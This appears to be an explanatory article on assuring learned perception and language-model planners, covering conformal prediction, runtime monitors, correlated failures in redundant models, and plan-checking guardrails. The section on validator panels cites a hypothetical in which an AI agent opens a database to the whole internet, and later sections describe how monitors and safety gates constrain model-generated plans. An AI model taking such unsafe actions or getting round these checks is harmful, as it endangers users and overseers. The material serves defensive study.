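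The method also works for measurements. If the 95th smallest error in measuring distance is 3 metres, the system treats a truck reported at 40 metres as being between 37 and 43 metres away, and the braking rule can use 37. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (2025) combines the method with a shield for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the taxiway centreline.

The 95% is an average over all the calibration sets that engineers might have drawn. With one particular set of 99, the true rate can easily be two percentage points higher or lower. Strict targets also need a lot of data, because a target error rate of α requires at least 1/α − 1 calibration examples. A 5% target needs at least 19, and a one-in-a-billion target needs 999,999,999. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) had five calibration runs on a real robot, too few for a 10% false-alarm target, which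 needs nine, so it used a 50% target.

### When the guarantee fails

The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, meaning every ordering of the 100 images is equally likely. Calibrating in summer and driving in winter breaks this assumption. So does calibrating on 99 consecutive video frames of one truck, which provide little more information than a single frame.

One response is to keep adjusting the threshold during operation. The robot monitor in *Streaming Failure Forecasting* does this using only successful runs. In simulation, it raised false alarms in 8% to 9% of successful runs, but in 19% to 37% when several changes occurred at once. In one set of tests, adjusting the threshold after every run, including failures, reduced the share of failing runs it caught from 94% to 29%, presumably because it had started to treat failures as normal.

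Even when exchangeability holds, errors may be concentrated in one group. If 2% of a car's driving is in heavy rain, the network could be wrong about every rainy image and still meet a 5% error target overall. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) gives the example of a skin-diagnosis system whose patients are 95% white and 5% black. With a 90% guarantee, the prediction set could include the right diagnosis for 92% of white patients but only 62% of black patients.

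*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found that the guarantee for forecasts of Alzheimer's disease held on average, but the forecasts failed too often for high-risk patients, such as carriers of the gene variant APOE4. Adjusting the method for each group fixed most of the shortfall, but not for the rarest groups, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients. This adjustment also requires someone to name the groups in advance, which is harder for a car that may encounter road conditions nobody thought of.

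### Why most alarms are false

A monitor that seems accurate can be useless when errors are rare. Suppose a perception model makes 100 errors in a million frames, and its monitor catches 95% of them but raises a false alarm in 1% of the other frames. The monitor would raise 95 real alarms and 9,999 false ones, so only about one alarm in 106 would be real. A car that processes 30 frames a second would get about 18 false alarms a minute.

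Requiring an alarm to persist over several frames can help, as can monitoring only for errors that could cause harm. For the first change, the table assumes that each error lasts three frames and that the monitor's mistakes in successive frames are independent. For the second, it assumes that all 100 errors occur in the 2% of frames with something in the car's path.

| Alarm rule | Real alarms | False alarms |
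|---|---|---|
| Any frame | 95 | 9,999 |
| Three frames in a row | 86 | 1 |
| Only frames with something in the path | 95 | 199 |

The result for persistence is far too optimistic, because a shadow that triggers a false alarm in one frame will probably trigger another in the next. *LSRE* (2025) reports a more realistic improvement. In 30 minutes of normal simulated driving, a filter that ignored brief warnings cut false alarms from 8.29% of frames to 0.98%, or about 18 seconds in total. The drives contained no real hazards, so they can't show how many real warnings the filter would delay or remove.

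*TRIM* found a much smaller benefit from using several lidar frames. To catch 80% of the errors, its best monitor raised false alarms in 50% of error-free frames, compared with 53.5% using single frames. Catching 95% of the errors raised the false-alarm rate to 76%.

Restricting alarms to hazards seems more promising, and it matches what the car needs. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates its monitor only on hazardous misperceptions, in scenarios such as a stopped car ahead. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) raises alarms only for predicted collisions and counts a run of consecutive alarms as one event. It compares monitors at false-alarm rates from one every two minutes to two a minute, far too many for a car on the road. Its 50 minutes of test driving were too short to measure a rate as low as one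 an hour. Even with no false alarms in that time, the test would show only that the rate was below about 3.6 an hour, by the same calculation as for failure-free hours.

How many false alarms a system can tolerate depends on how it responds to them. *RESCUE* calculated the false-alarm rate above which acting on alarms does a robot more harm than good. For one robot model, that rate was about 1%. The monitor caught 88% of failures but raised false alarms in 7.25% of successful runs, so the robot would have done better to ignore it.

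### How often monitors catch real errors

Hodge and colleagues reviewed the field in October 2025 and found little work on verifying these detectors in safety-critical settings. They also warned that some researchers treat "unfamiliar" as if it meant "unsafe". Two experiments from 2026 show how much the distinction matters.

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) added three monitors to a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. One uses the aircraft's position and attitude to check that it is on a permitted approach. Another compares image properties such as brightness with those of the training images. The third checks whether the network's internal features fall within the ranges recorded for correct detections. The table gives error rates for rejected and accepted images, calculated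 from their results on 2,212 synthetic images.

| Monitor | Images rejected | Errors among rejected images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 20.2% |
| Operating conditions | 20.5% | 22% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 19.1% | 21% | 19.9% |
| Network features | 10.6% | 38% | 18.1% |
| All three | 40.8% | 24% | 17.7% |

Together the monitors rejected 48% of the errors, but they rejected 41% of all images, and rejecting that many at random would have removed 41% of the errors. The images that failed the checks on operating conditions or image properties were hardly more error-prone than the rest. Only the monitor of network features clearly did better than chance.

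The image check was deliberately simple, and it reacted strongly when the researchers damaged the images. With moderate blur, it rejected every image, including the 58% that the network had handled correctly. The feature monitor missed 94% of errors under the heaviest noise. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

*Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) tested whether monitors could find photographs in which a detector had missed a person. Three standard out-of-distribution methods had AUROCs of 52% to 54%, close to guessing. A monitor trained on examples of the detector's failures reached 93%. It compares the detector's features with those of a general-purpose image model, and is trained so that the two match when the detector has found everyone.

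With a threshold meant to reject only 5% of good images, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the images the monitor accepted, up from 64.3% without the monitor, but still missed about one person in six. On unfamiliar images, such as cartoons, sketches and bad weather, the average share of people found rose only from 29% to 34%. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for unfamiliar images too, which contradicts its results.

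Training on actual failures therefore seems to be the best approach, at least while conditions stay familiar. Much of the improvement probably came from the labelled failures and the extra image model, because a simpler comparison method using both reached 83.7%. However, engineers must first collect enough failures, and must collect them again when they retrain the detector.

Results for robots also vary widely by task. *ReAP* (2026) compared failure monitors on real robots using balanced accuracy, which averages the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged. Guessing scores 50%. The paper's monitor scored 71% on folding cloth, 80% on picking up cubes and 90% on stacking plates, while some others scored barely above 50%.

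### NASA's runway-centreline monitor

Monitors can also use explicit rules that engineers can read and verify. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann, 2024) describes one such monitor, designed at NASA for an unmanned aircraft that steers along a runway in a flight simulator. As in Cofer's taxiing demonstration, the aircraft steers using a network that locates the centreline in camera images.

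The researchers ran many simulations to find out when the system fails. Its success rate dropped after 14:00 because the aircraft then cast a shadow on the runway, and the network had trained on images from 9:00. They therefore set a rule that the system may operate only between 9:00 and 14:30.

Other rules check the camera image for blur, poor brightness and dirt on the lens. The network's estimates must not jump around or stay frozen for long. If the aircraft is already near the right edge of the runway, it must not keep pointing further right for more than ten seconds. Most rules tolerate short violations to avoid too many false alarms.

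When a rule fails, the monitor can switch to a second network. In the tests, one network worked better overall but failed when dirt covered certain parts of the lens, while the other was less accurate but less sensitive to dirt. If neither meets the requirements, the system switches to a fallback. Another rule prevents it from switching back and forth.

He and Schumann don't report how many errors the rules catch or how often they raise false alarms. A network can also be wrong while its estimates stay smooth and plausible. *Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* describes a taxiing network that mistook other runway markings for the centreline, an error that rules checking for jumps and frozen values might miss.

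### Declining to answer

A model abstains by giving no answer when a monitor or its own confidence suggests the answer would be unreliable. Zheng and colleagues want perception components to report "unknown" or a degraded status whenever uncertainty exceeds a set limit, so that the planner doesn't treat a guess as fact.

Abstaining lowers coverage, the share of cases the model answers. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and gets 100 wrong. If it abstains on the 200 least certain and 60 of its errors are among them, coverage falls to 80% and the error rate on the scans it answers falls from 10% to 5%. The runway monitors reduced coverage much further, to 59%, for a smaller drop in the error rate, from 20.2% to 17.7%.

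With conformal prediction, a natural rule is to abstain unless the set contains exactly one answer. The 5% error target covers all cases, however, so the error rate among the cases the model answers can be higher. Suppose 500 of 1,000 sets contain several answers, always including the right one, and the other 500 contain one answer each. All 50 permitted errors can then fall among those other 500, which would make the model wrong in 10% of the cases it answers. Engineers must therefore measure the error rate on those cases separately.

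Abstaining is safe only if a fallback can take over. A diagnostic model can leave a difficult scan to a doctor, and an aircraft can abandon a landing if the warning comes early enough. A car travelling at 30 metres per second must respond immediately when its perception model abstains, for example by slowing down. If that model abstained as often as the runway monitors rejected images, the fallback would control the car about 40% of the time.

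## Do several different models fail less often together?

A car could carry two or more perception models and act on their combined answer, instead of handing over control whenever a single model is unsure. Engineers call this redundancy. How much it helps depends on how often the models are wrong at the same time.

### What each kind of redundancy can mask

The simplest kind of redundancy is replication, in which several computers run identical copies of a program. It protects against a broken computer but not against a learned mistake, because identical networks given the same image produce the same output, so if one copy misses an overturned truck, they all do. Design diversity uses different programs or networks for the same job, and sensor diversity also gives them data from different sensors. Bansal and colleagues combine the two by checking a camera-based neural network with a classical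 lidar detector.

| Fault | Identical copies | Different networks, same camera | Different networks and sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One computer breaks | Masked | Masked | Masked |
| A network can't recognise overturned trucks | Not masked | Masked if the others can | Masked if the others can |
| Low sun blinds the camera | Not masked | Not masked | Masked if the other sensors still work |
| The requirements leave out a hazard | Not masked | Not masked | Not masked |

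The car also needs a rule for combining the channels' answers. With two channels, it can brake when either one reports a truck. It then misses a truck only if both channels miss it, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. With three channels, a majority vote can overrule a single miss or false alarm, but it fails when two channels are wrong at the same time.

### Why a small overlap matters

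Suppose two channels each miss a truck once in 1,000 demands, where a demand is a time when the car needs the right answer. If they fail independently, meaning that a miss by one doesn't change the chance of a miss by the other, both miss the same truck once in 1,000 × 1,000 demands, or once in a million.

Now suppose that 10% of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as snow covering all the sensors. These common-cause failures disable the pair once in 10,000 demands, about 100 times as often as multiplication predicts. The remaining failures coincide less than once in a million demands, so improving either channel in other ways would barely reduce the pair's failure rate.

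For two channels with the same failure rate p, the general formula is

chance that both fail = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they fail independently, 1 if they always fail together and 0.1 in the snow example. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help...?* that ρ must be about as small as p before redundancy helps nearly as much as it would if failures were independent. For these channels, ρ would have to be about 0.001.

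### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers hoped that if separate teams wrote the same program, a method called N-version programming, the versions would fail independently. The best-known test of that hope is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by Knight and Leveson. They gave 27 students at two universities the same specification for a missile-defence program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor, and did not allow them to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before they ran it on a million more and compared its output with that of a trusted reference program.

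Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and six of those never failed. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed on the same input about 127 times, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). This actually happened 1,255 times, including two inputs on which eight programs failed together.

Some programmers made the same subtle mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one programmer checked only one of the two ways three points can lie on a straight line. Programs from both universities shared faults, so a common teacher doesn't explain them. Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.

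Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and his former students objected that the programs were small, the process was casual and the testing was inadequate. They argued that a more rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' own experiments, wherever failure rates were available, and that the critics had not tested for independence. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics tested 20 other programs for independence and also rejected it.

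I think Knight and Leveson won the argument about independence, but they never said that voting was useless. In their experiment, a single program failed on about one in 1,400 inputs on average, and a majority vote of three failed on about one in 25,000. Voting therefore made the system roughly 18 times more reliable. That is a valuable improvement, but much smaller than if the programs had failed independently, in which case the vote would have failed on about one input in a million.

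*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. Of 69 programs, 48 passed the first 200 tests. In the million tests that followed, two or more failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. The most common mistake, made by many programs, was to calculate the circle that passes through three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from different companies made it, in all three programming languages.

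Voting also reduced failures here, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a vote of three. But one program failed 10,469 times, and without it the single-program average would have been 173. Much of the benefit therefore came from outvoting that program, which better testing might have rejected.

### How often learned models make the same mistake

Neural networks have the same problem. Gottschalk and colleagues trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters. When both learned from the same images, their errors had a correlation of 0.71. Training them on separate images reduced it to 0.58, while giving them different architectures or starting weights made almost no difference. At a correlation of 0.58, two channels that each fail once in 1,000 demands would fail together about once in 1,700, so the second would add very little protection.

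These were simple networks with error rates of around 10%, and a car's networks could behave differently. More worryingly, the errors were most strongly correlated on images where the networks were confident. A second network was therefore least likely to catch the mistakes that a confidence monitor would also miss.

For language models there is much more evidence. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one contradicts the other. The right answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen. If k models have an average correlation of φ between their errors, the number of independent votes they are worth is

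k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine models with a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent models. Adding more models of the same kind could never raise that number above 2.6. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a similar problem with 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The first three rows below are Kohli's tests.

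| Task | Models voting | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relations between sentences (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Relations between sentences (SNLI) | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Choosing the likelier explanation (AlphaNLI) | 9 | 91.2% | 88.7% |
| Questions on Colombian law | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison is a little unfair to voting, because nobody knows for certain which model is best until someone has marked the answers. Still, in most of these cases, a developer with a reasonable test set could have picked a model that did at least as well as the panel.

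Choosing models from different developers helps somewhat. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or base architecture, and also between more accurate models. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had twelve models write programs and simulated votes among the programs. Votes among three programs from the same model achieved 27% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, compared with 44% when the programs came from at least two models. Changing the prompt made little difference. However, the stronger models in this study had more distinctive failures, so better models may not always converge on the same errors.

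Lowering the correlation can have little effect on how often models fail together. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) compared 15 models by reading their judgements of true and false claims from their internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and with another way of reading the models it rose slightly. This is because joint failure depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation (see the formula above), so a more accurate second model can reduce joint failures more than a less correlated one.

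### Can a carmaker multiply camera and radar failure rates?

Mobileye, which develops driverless-car technology, builds one perception subsystem that uses only cameras and another that uses radar and lidar. It describes the probability of missing a critical object as "the product of missing the object in each subsystem separately". In *AV Safety Demands True Redundancy*, its chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the design to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone and asking how likely both are to crash at once. According to Mobileye's *True Redundancy*, the design cuts the driving data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands.

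If two subsystems each missed a critical object once in 10,000 hours, and their failures were independent, both would miss at the same time once in 100 million hours. But if just 1% of the misses had a shared cause, both would miss about once in a million hours.

There is good reason to expect a low correlation between camera and radar failures, because the two sensors work on different physical principles. Low sun, for example, doesn't affect radar. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper in which Mobileye's researchers first made the argument, also doesn't require full independence, because the argument still holds if joint failures are rarer than the product of the separate failure rates. But heavy snow can affect several sensors at once, and two networks trained by the same company may both have had too few examples of overturned trailers in their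 training data. Mobileye's account of its method doesn't report how often both subsystems miss the same object.

Gottschalk and colleagues imitated different sensors in a toy experiment by having networks view three-dimensional digits from different directions. This lowered the correlation between the networks' failures more than the other measures they tried, but not enough to justify multiplying the failure probabilities. They caution that real cameras, radar and lidar differ more from one another than the toy sensors did.

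Proving independence is the bigger problem. By the same calculation as for failure-free hours, about 3,000 demands without a failure are enough to show that one channel fails at most once in 1,000. Showing directly that two channels fail together at most once in a million takes about 3 million. Multiplying the channels' separate failure rates can replace that testing only if the correlation between their failures is low enough, and Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that proving this takes about as much data as testing the pair directly. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for conventional software, experiments cannot justify assuming independence at ultra-high reliability.

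Separate subsystems are still a good idea. If the pair handled 300,000 varied demands without a joint failure, that would support a joint failure rate of one in 100,000, which is 100 times lower than either channel's rate of one in 1,000. A carmaker could claim that rate without assuming that the channels fail independently. But the evidence doesn't support multiplying the two channels' failure rates to decide how much testing is needed.

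### Estimating the overlap

The most direct method is to run all the channels on the same labelled cases and count how often they fail together. In the study by Nogueira and colleagues, failures overlapped more on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum size. A test set therefore needs plenty of edge cases, since ordinary cases alone may understate how often the channels fail together.

With three or more models, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the models fail together. Three models that each fail half the time, with no correlation between any two, could all fail together a quarter of the time or never. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 were wrong on 17 problems, or 5.2%, while a standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted 2.3%. Any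 system that picks one of the models' answers would therefore be wrong on at least 5.2% of these problems. The estimate rests on only 17 cases, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 3.0% to 8.1%.

Gorbett and colleagues found a way to detect some shared errors without labels. They ask two models about opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share at least one error, whichever claim is true. The rate at which this happens is a lower bound on how often the models err together. The true rate can be much higher, because two models that both accept only the false claim are as consistent as two models that are right, so the method misses their shared error.

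### Panels that vote on an action

*Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) uses a panel of language models to check changes to cloud systems. In one example, an AI agent tries to fix a database connection by opening the database to the whole internet. The agent has permission to change the firewall, so ordinary access rules allow the command.

1. The agent submits the exact change, the conditions that must still hold afterwards and the evidence behind its decision.
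2. The system selects validators from different model families and gives them different roles, such as security auditor or database administrator. They can read information but can't change anything.
3. Each validator approves or rejects the change. The system weights the votes by past reliability and demands stronger approval for riskier changes. Some roles have a veto.
4. A separate gate carries out the change only after checking that the required votes are genuine and refer to that exact change.

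In tests based on 500 scenarios, a single validator approved 18.5% of unsafe changes and the panel approved 0.3%. This is a much larger improvement than the voting results above would suggest. The vetoes and strict thresholds probably account for part of it, since they make approval harder even when the validators' errors overlap. He and Yu left ambiguous scenarios out of the safety results, and those may be the cases that models are most likely to get wrong together. The validators also share evidence, so one stale reading could mislead all of them.

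The panel added a typical delay of 1.45 to 4.12 seconds, depending on the risk. That is fine for a firewall change, but a car moving at 30 metres per second would travel 44 to 124 metres in that time.

### When disagreement is a useful alarm

Redundancy can be more useful for detecting errors than for correcting them. In the example where 10% of failures have a shared cause, comparing the two channels exposes the other 90%, because the channels disagree. Knight and Leveson describe a Swedish railway system that ran two programs and turned the signals red whenever their results differed. The system didn't have to determine which program was right, because stopping the trains was safe either way.

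Agreement is weaker evidence. In Kohli's first test, all nine models agreed on 319 of 1,000 items. The panel was right on 90.9% of those and about 63% of the rest. Sending every disputed item to a person would have caught about 250 of the panel's 280 errors, but the person would have had to review 68% of the items. The other 30 or so errors would have been missed because all nine models gave the same wrong answer.

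A third source can help locate the fault. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) compares the outputs of a simulated car's lidar, camera and radar detectors in pairs and uses the pattern of mismatches to work out which has failed. If the lidar and radar agree with each other but not with the camera, the camera has probably failed, unless the other two share a fault.

Using several models together works best when the question has one right answer, such as whether a truck is in the lane. Two planners can disagree about whether to wait behind the truck or overtake it, and both plans may be safe.

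## How are language-based reasoning models kept within limits?

The collision-avoidance networks in ACAS Xu choose from five pieces of advice, so engineers can write down which ones would be wrong in a given encounter. A reasoning model can answer in any words, and may answer the same question differently the second time. Its goals are also stated in words, and an instruction such as "overtake when it is safe" leaves open what counts as safe.

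These models can also be slow. In *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 took an average of 18.9 seconds to reason step by step about an unusual scene. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 566 metres in that time.

### Propose, check, execute

The usual proposal is to let the model plan but not act. The model writes a structured plan, an independent program checks it against explicit rules, and a conventional controller carries out the plans that pass. Zheng and colleagues, in their October 2026 agenda for foundation models, describe this as separating capability from authority. They also keep a verified controller as a fallback, as in the Simplex architecture.

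The plan has to use a fixed vocabulary, so that "pop into the packing area" becomes something like "enter(packing_zone)". *SLoSa* (2026) distinguishes three ways a robot's plan can fail the check. It may name an action or object that doesn't exist. It may contain an impossible step, such as picking up a box with a full gripper. Or it may break a safety rule even though every step is possible.

A classical planning program works out the state of the world after each action and discards any sequence of actions that breaks a constraint. A language model writes the sequence as text and, as *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) points out, doesn't inherently simulate the states in between. A checker therefore works out those states and tests them against the constraints.

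To check a plan, a guardrail needs a description of the world in the same vocabulary as the plan. Zheng and colleagues call this a symbolic world model. It lists objects, their properties and the relations between them, such as "person 3 is in the packing zone". They want each entry to include its source, its uncertainty and how long it stays valid, because a position that was right two seconds ago may be wrong now.

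They also want each component to have an assume-guarantee contract, which states the conditions the component requires and what it delivers under them. Suppose a warehouse robot's perception model assumes good lighting and a clean lens, and guarantees to report every person's position to within 30 cm. The planner assumes position errors of at most 50 cm and guarantees to stay one metre from every reported position. The contracts are compatible because the perception model's errors are within the planner's limit, and the planned path stays at least 70 cm from any person. If a new perception model has errors of up to 60 cm, engineers can see the mismatch before anyone switches the robot on. If the new model meets the old contract, they may not need to verify the whole system again.

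However, a guarantee for a learned model can rarely cover "every person". It will be a percentage under stated conditions, and any claim about the whole robot has to account for that percentage. The agenda is a research plan and doesn't measure how well such contracts work in practice.

### Checking a plan step by step

Suppose the robot has to fetch a box, and the rule is that the robot never enters the packing zone while a person is there. Engineers can write this in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of states:

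G ¬(enter ∧ person)

G means "at every step", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". "Enter" is true at the step when the robot crosses into the zone, and "person" is true whenever someone is in it. The model proposes driving to the gate, entering and picking up the box. The checker works through the plan using the world model, which lists a person in the zone.

| Step | Robot enters? | Person in zone? | Rule |
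|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Drive to the gate | No | Yes | Holds |
| 2. Enter the zone | Yes | Yes | Broken |
| 3. Pick up the box | – | – | Not checked |

The checker rejects the plan and reports that step 2 breaks the rule. The model then adds a step, "wait at the gate until the zone is empty". In the new plan, "person" is false when the robot enters, so the plan passes.

The new plan is based only on a prediction that the zone will be empty, so the robot must check again just before it enters. SafeGate, described in *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), makes such checks before and after every action. If a condition fails, it stops the robot, and the planner cannot cancel the stop.

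### Translating the rule

Now suppose the person walks back in while the robot is picking up the box. The rule still holds, because the zone was empty when the robot entered. If the safety manager meant that the robot and a person must never share the zone, the right formula was

G ¬(inside ∧ person)

where "inside" is true for as long as the robot is in the zone. This rule is much harder to satisfy, since the robot doesn't control where people walk, and the warehouse might need a locked gate. The checker will apply either formula perfectly, including the wrong one.

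Language models can draft such formulas from ordinary sentences. Zheng and colleagues recommend checking that each draft has correct syntax, is consistent and can be satisfied by some behaviour. Both formulas above would pass these checks, so to find the mistake, someone has to compare the formula with what the manager meant or run a test in which a person walks back in.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how often models lose details of this kind in air traffic control. Eight models had to extract the action, the aircraft's callsign, the altitude, any conditions and other details from 500 instructions from controllers to pilots. Without added rules and examples in the prompt, GPT-5.4 did best. It scored 0.74 on a standard accuracy measure, but it recovered every action and all its required details in only 44% of the instructions. With the rules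 and examples, the best result for any model was 61%.

The models were particularly weak at extracting conditions. Dropping "after RIVER" from "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" removes only two words, but a pilot who follows the shortened instruction may climb too early. Four of the models extracted an average of 19% of conditions exactly without rules or examples, and 54% with both. Some misses may be minor, because the test also counts an extraction as wrong if the phrase starts or ends in the wrong place.

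Chang and colleagues propose a stricter score in which correct minor details can't make up for a serious error. They asked 40 controllers how serious it would be to lose each kind of information, and used the answers as weights. If the details a model gets wrong carry a share m of an action's total weight, the score is roughly

10^(−5m)

In one example, a model changes "descend flight level 240" to 250. The altitude carries 32% of the weight, so an ordinary weighted average is 0.68, while the stricter score is about 0.02. GPT-5.4 averaged 0.54 on the stricter score. This score correlated more closely with controllers' ratings than the standard measure did (0.68 against 0.44). But the 5 in its formula comes from a small constant chosen to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, so 0.54 is hard to interpret by itself. The 44% is more informative. For budget reasons, the test didn't cover all current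 commercial models, and the best ones may do better.

### Is a person really there?

The checker reads the "person" entry in the world model and does not observe the zone directly. If the perception model misses someone crouching behind a pallet, the entry is false and the checker approves the plan. If the perception model misses one person in 200, the checker would approve about one in 200 attempts to enter an occupied zone, even with a perfect formula and no bugs.

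One remedy is to treat an "unknown" from the perception model as "yes", but if the model often returns "unknown", the robot may spend much of its time waiting at the gate. *EvoPlan* (2026) applies its rules to measurements of the robot and its surroundings as well as to the plan. This can show when a robot has drifted off its planned path, but the person's position still has to come from a sensor. A separate detector that doesn't use the camera network, like the lidar check in Perception Simplex, would help more.

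### SafeGate's results

Before a plan is made, SafeGate uses a language model to look for hazards in the command, the surroundings and what is known about the user. A conventional program matches these hazards to human-written templates. SafeGate then applies fixed rules to accept the command, reject it or ask for more information. If the command is accepted, the templates supply the conditions that the plan checker enforces.

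Obi and colleagues tested the first part on 230 commands, including 100 unsafe and 83 safe ones. They compared it with two language models that had safety instructions in their prompts, and with SELP and RoboGuard, two earlier systems that rely on written constraints.

| System | Unsafe commands accepted | Safe commands accepted |
|---|---|---|
| SafeGate | 0% | 93% |
| GPT-4o with instructions | 0% | 52% |
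| Gemini 2.5 Flash with instructions | 0% | 12% |
| SELP | 26% | 86% |
| RoboGuard | 39% | 75% |

GPT-4o also accepted no unsafe commands on this test, but SafeGate let the robot do nearly twice as many harmless jobs. Zero failures in 100 is consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 3%. The comparison with SELP is a little unfair because SELP was designed for safe commands and checks only the planning.

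Most of the remaining commands were ambiguous, such as bringing an unidentified bottle from the fridge to someone in the bedroom. The right response was to ask what was in the bottle. SafeGate asked for more information in only 28% of the ambiguous cases, while GPT-4o did so in 91%.

In a simulated home, SafeGate blocked all 30 hazardous tasks, while RoboGuard allowed 28 of them. A system that refused everything would have scored as well as SafeGate, because none of the 30 tasks was safe.

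These figures are for commands rather than plans. Obi and colleagues tested the plan checker on a real robot but describe the outcome only in words, without counting unsafe plans before and after checking. The reasoning behind plan checking is sound, but their results don't show how much safer it makes a robot in practice.

### Giving a slow model time to answer

Unlike a warehouse robot, which can stop, a flying drone has to keep moving while it waits for a model's output. Sinha and colleagues built AESOP, which combines a fast alarm with a slow reasoner.

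1. Before the flight, the team converts descriptions of normal scenes into embeddings, lists of numbers that are close together when the descriptions have similar meanings.
2. During the flight, a small model does the same for the current scene about 20 times a second. If the result is too far from anything in the normal records, it raises an alarm.
3. A large language model then decides whether the drone should carry on or use one of several prepared fallbacks, such as landing in a field.
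4. While it waits for the answer, the drone follows a path from which it can still reach every fallback on offer. This usually makes it slow down.

Sinha and colleagues prove that if the drone starts with at least one reachable fallback and the language model always answers within a set time, the drone will reach whichever fallback the language model chooses. The proof also assumes that the drone moves as its mathematical model predicts. In 500 simulated scenarios, AESOP reached the chosen fallback every time. A planner that kept fallbacks available but ignored the delay succeeded in 23% of the scenarios, and one that started planning only after the decision succeeded in 15%.

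These percentages don't measure whether the model chose well. In a separate written test of unusual situations for an air taxi, GPT-4 failed to call for a fallback in 11% of the dangerous ones. The simulation also allowed 1.5 seconds for an answer. On the real drone's computer, GPT-4 took 18.9 seconds on average and a smaller, faster model took 3.1, so the proof would not have covered either model under that limit. Newer models may be faster, but engineers need to measure the longest delay, including network delay, before they rely on the guarantee.

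FORTRESS, presented in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), runs its slow models before an alarm occurs. While a drone is flying normally, one model marks possible landing places in the camera image, which takes about 6 seconds. Another lists nearby dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature", which takes 4 to 16 seconds. When an alarm comes, the drone only has to compare its surroundings with this list and plan a route that avoids the dangerous areas. This takes about 1.3 seconds on average, in which time the car in the earlier example would travel 39 metres.

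The comparison can tell a ladder from a person standing on a ladder, which a purely geometric check would treat alike. On data from a walking robot in a room under construction, it reached a balanced accuracy of 90%, slightly better than querying a slow reasoning model on the spot (87%). However, that result came from the best of several embedding models. Two others scored 73% and 66% on the same data, and the best model had scored only 72% on descriptions of scenes at sea. A team would have to choose its embedding model before knowing which would work best. FORTRESS also draws a circle of fixed size around each hazard, so it isn't designed for hazards that move.

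### Checking advice as well as actions

Some reasoning models only advise people, but a program can check their advice in the same way. *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for advice to chemical plant operators. A model might correctly diagnose a cooling failure in a reactor, then recommend a step that relies on a faulty flow meter or that it has no authority to order. ADMITBench therefore evaluates the proposed action separately from the diagnosis.

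The model's answer becomes a structured record of the action, the evidence for it, the model's level of authority and the way to undo the action if it goes wrong. The record then has to pass five tests:

- It is complete and valid.
- Its evidence is available, up to date and consistent with the state of the plant.
- It deals with the hazard that matters, or passes the decision to someone else.
- Procedures allow this adviser to propose this action in this situation.
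- Rules or a simulation predict no unacceptable consequences within a set time.

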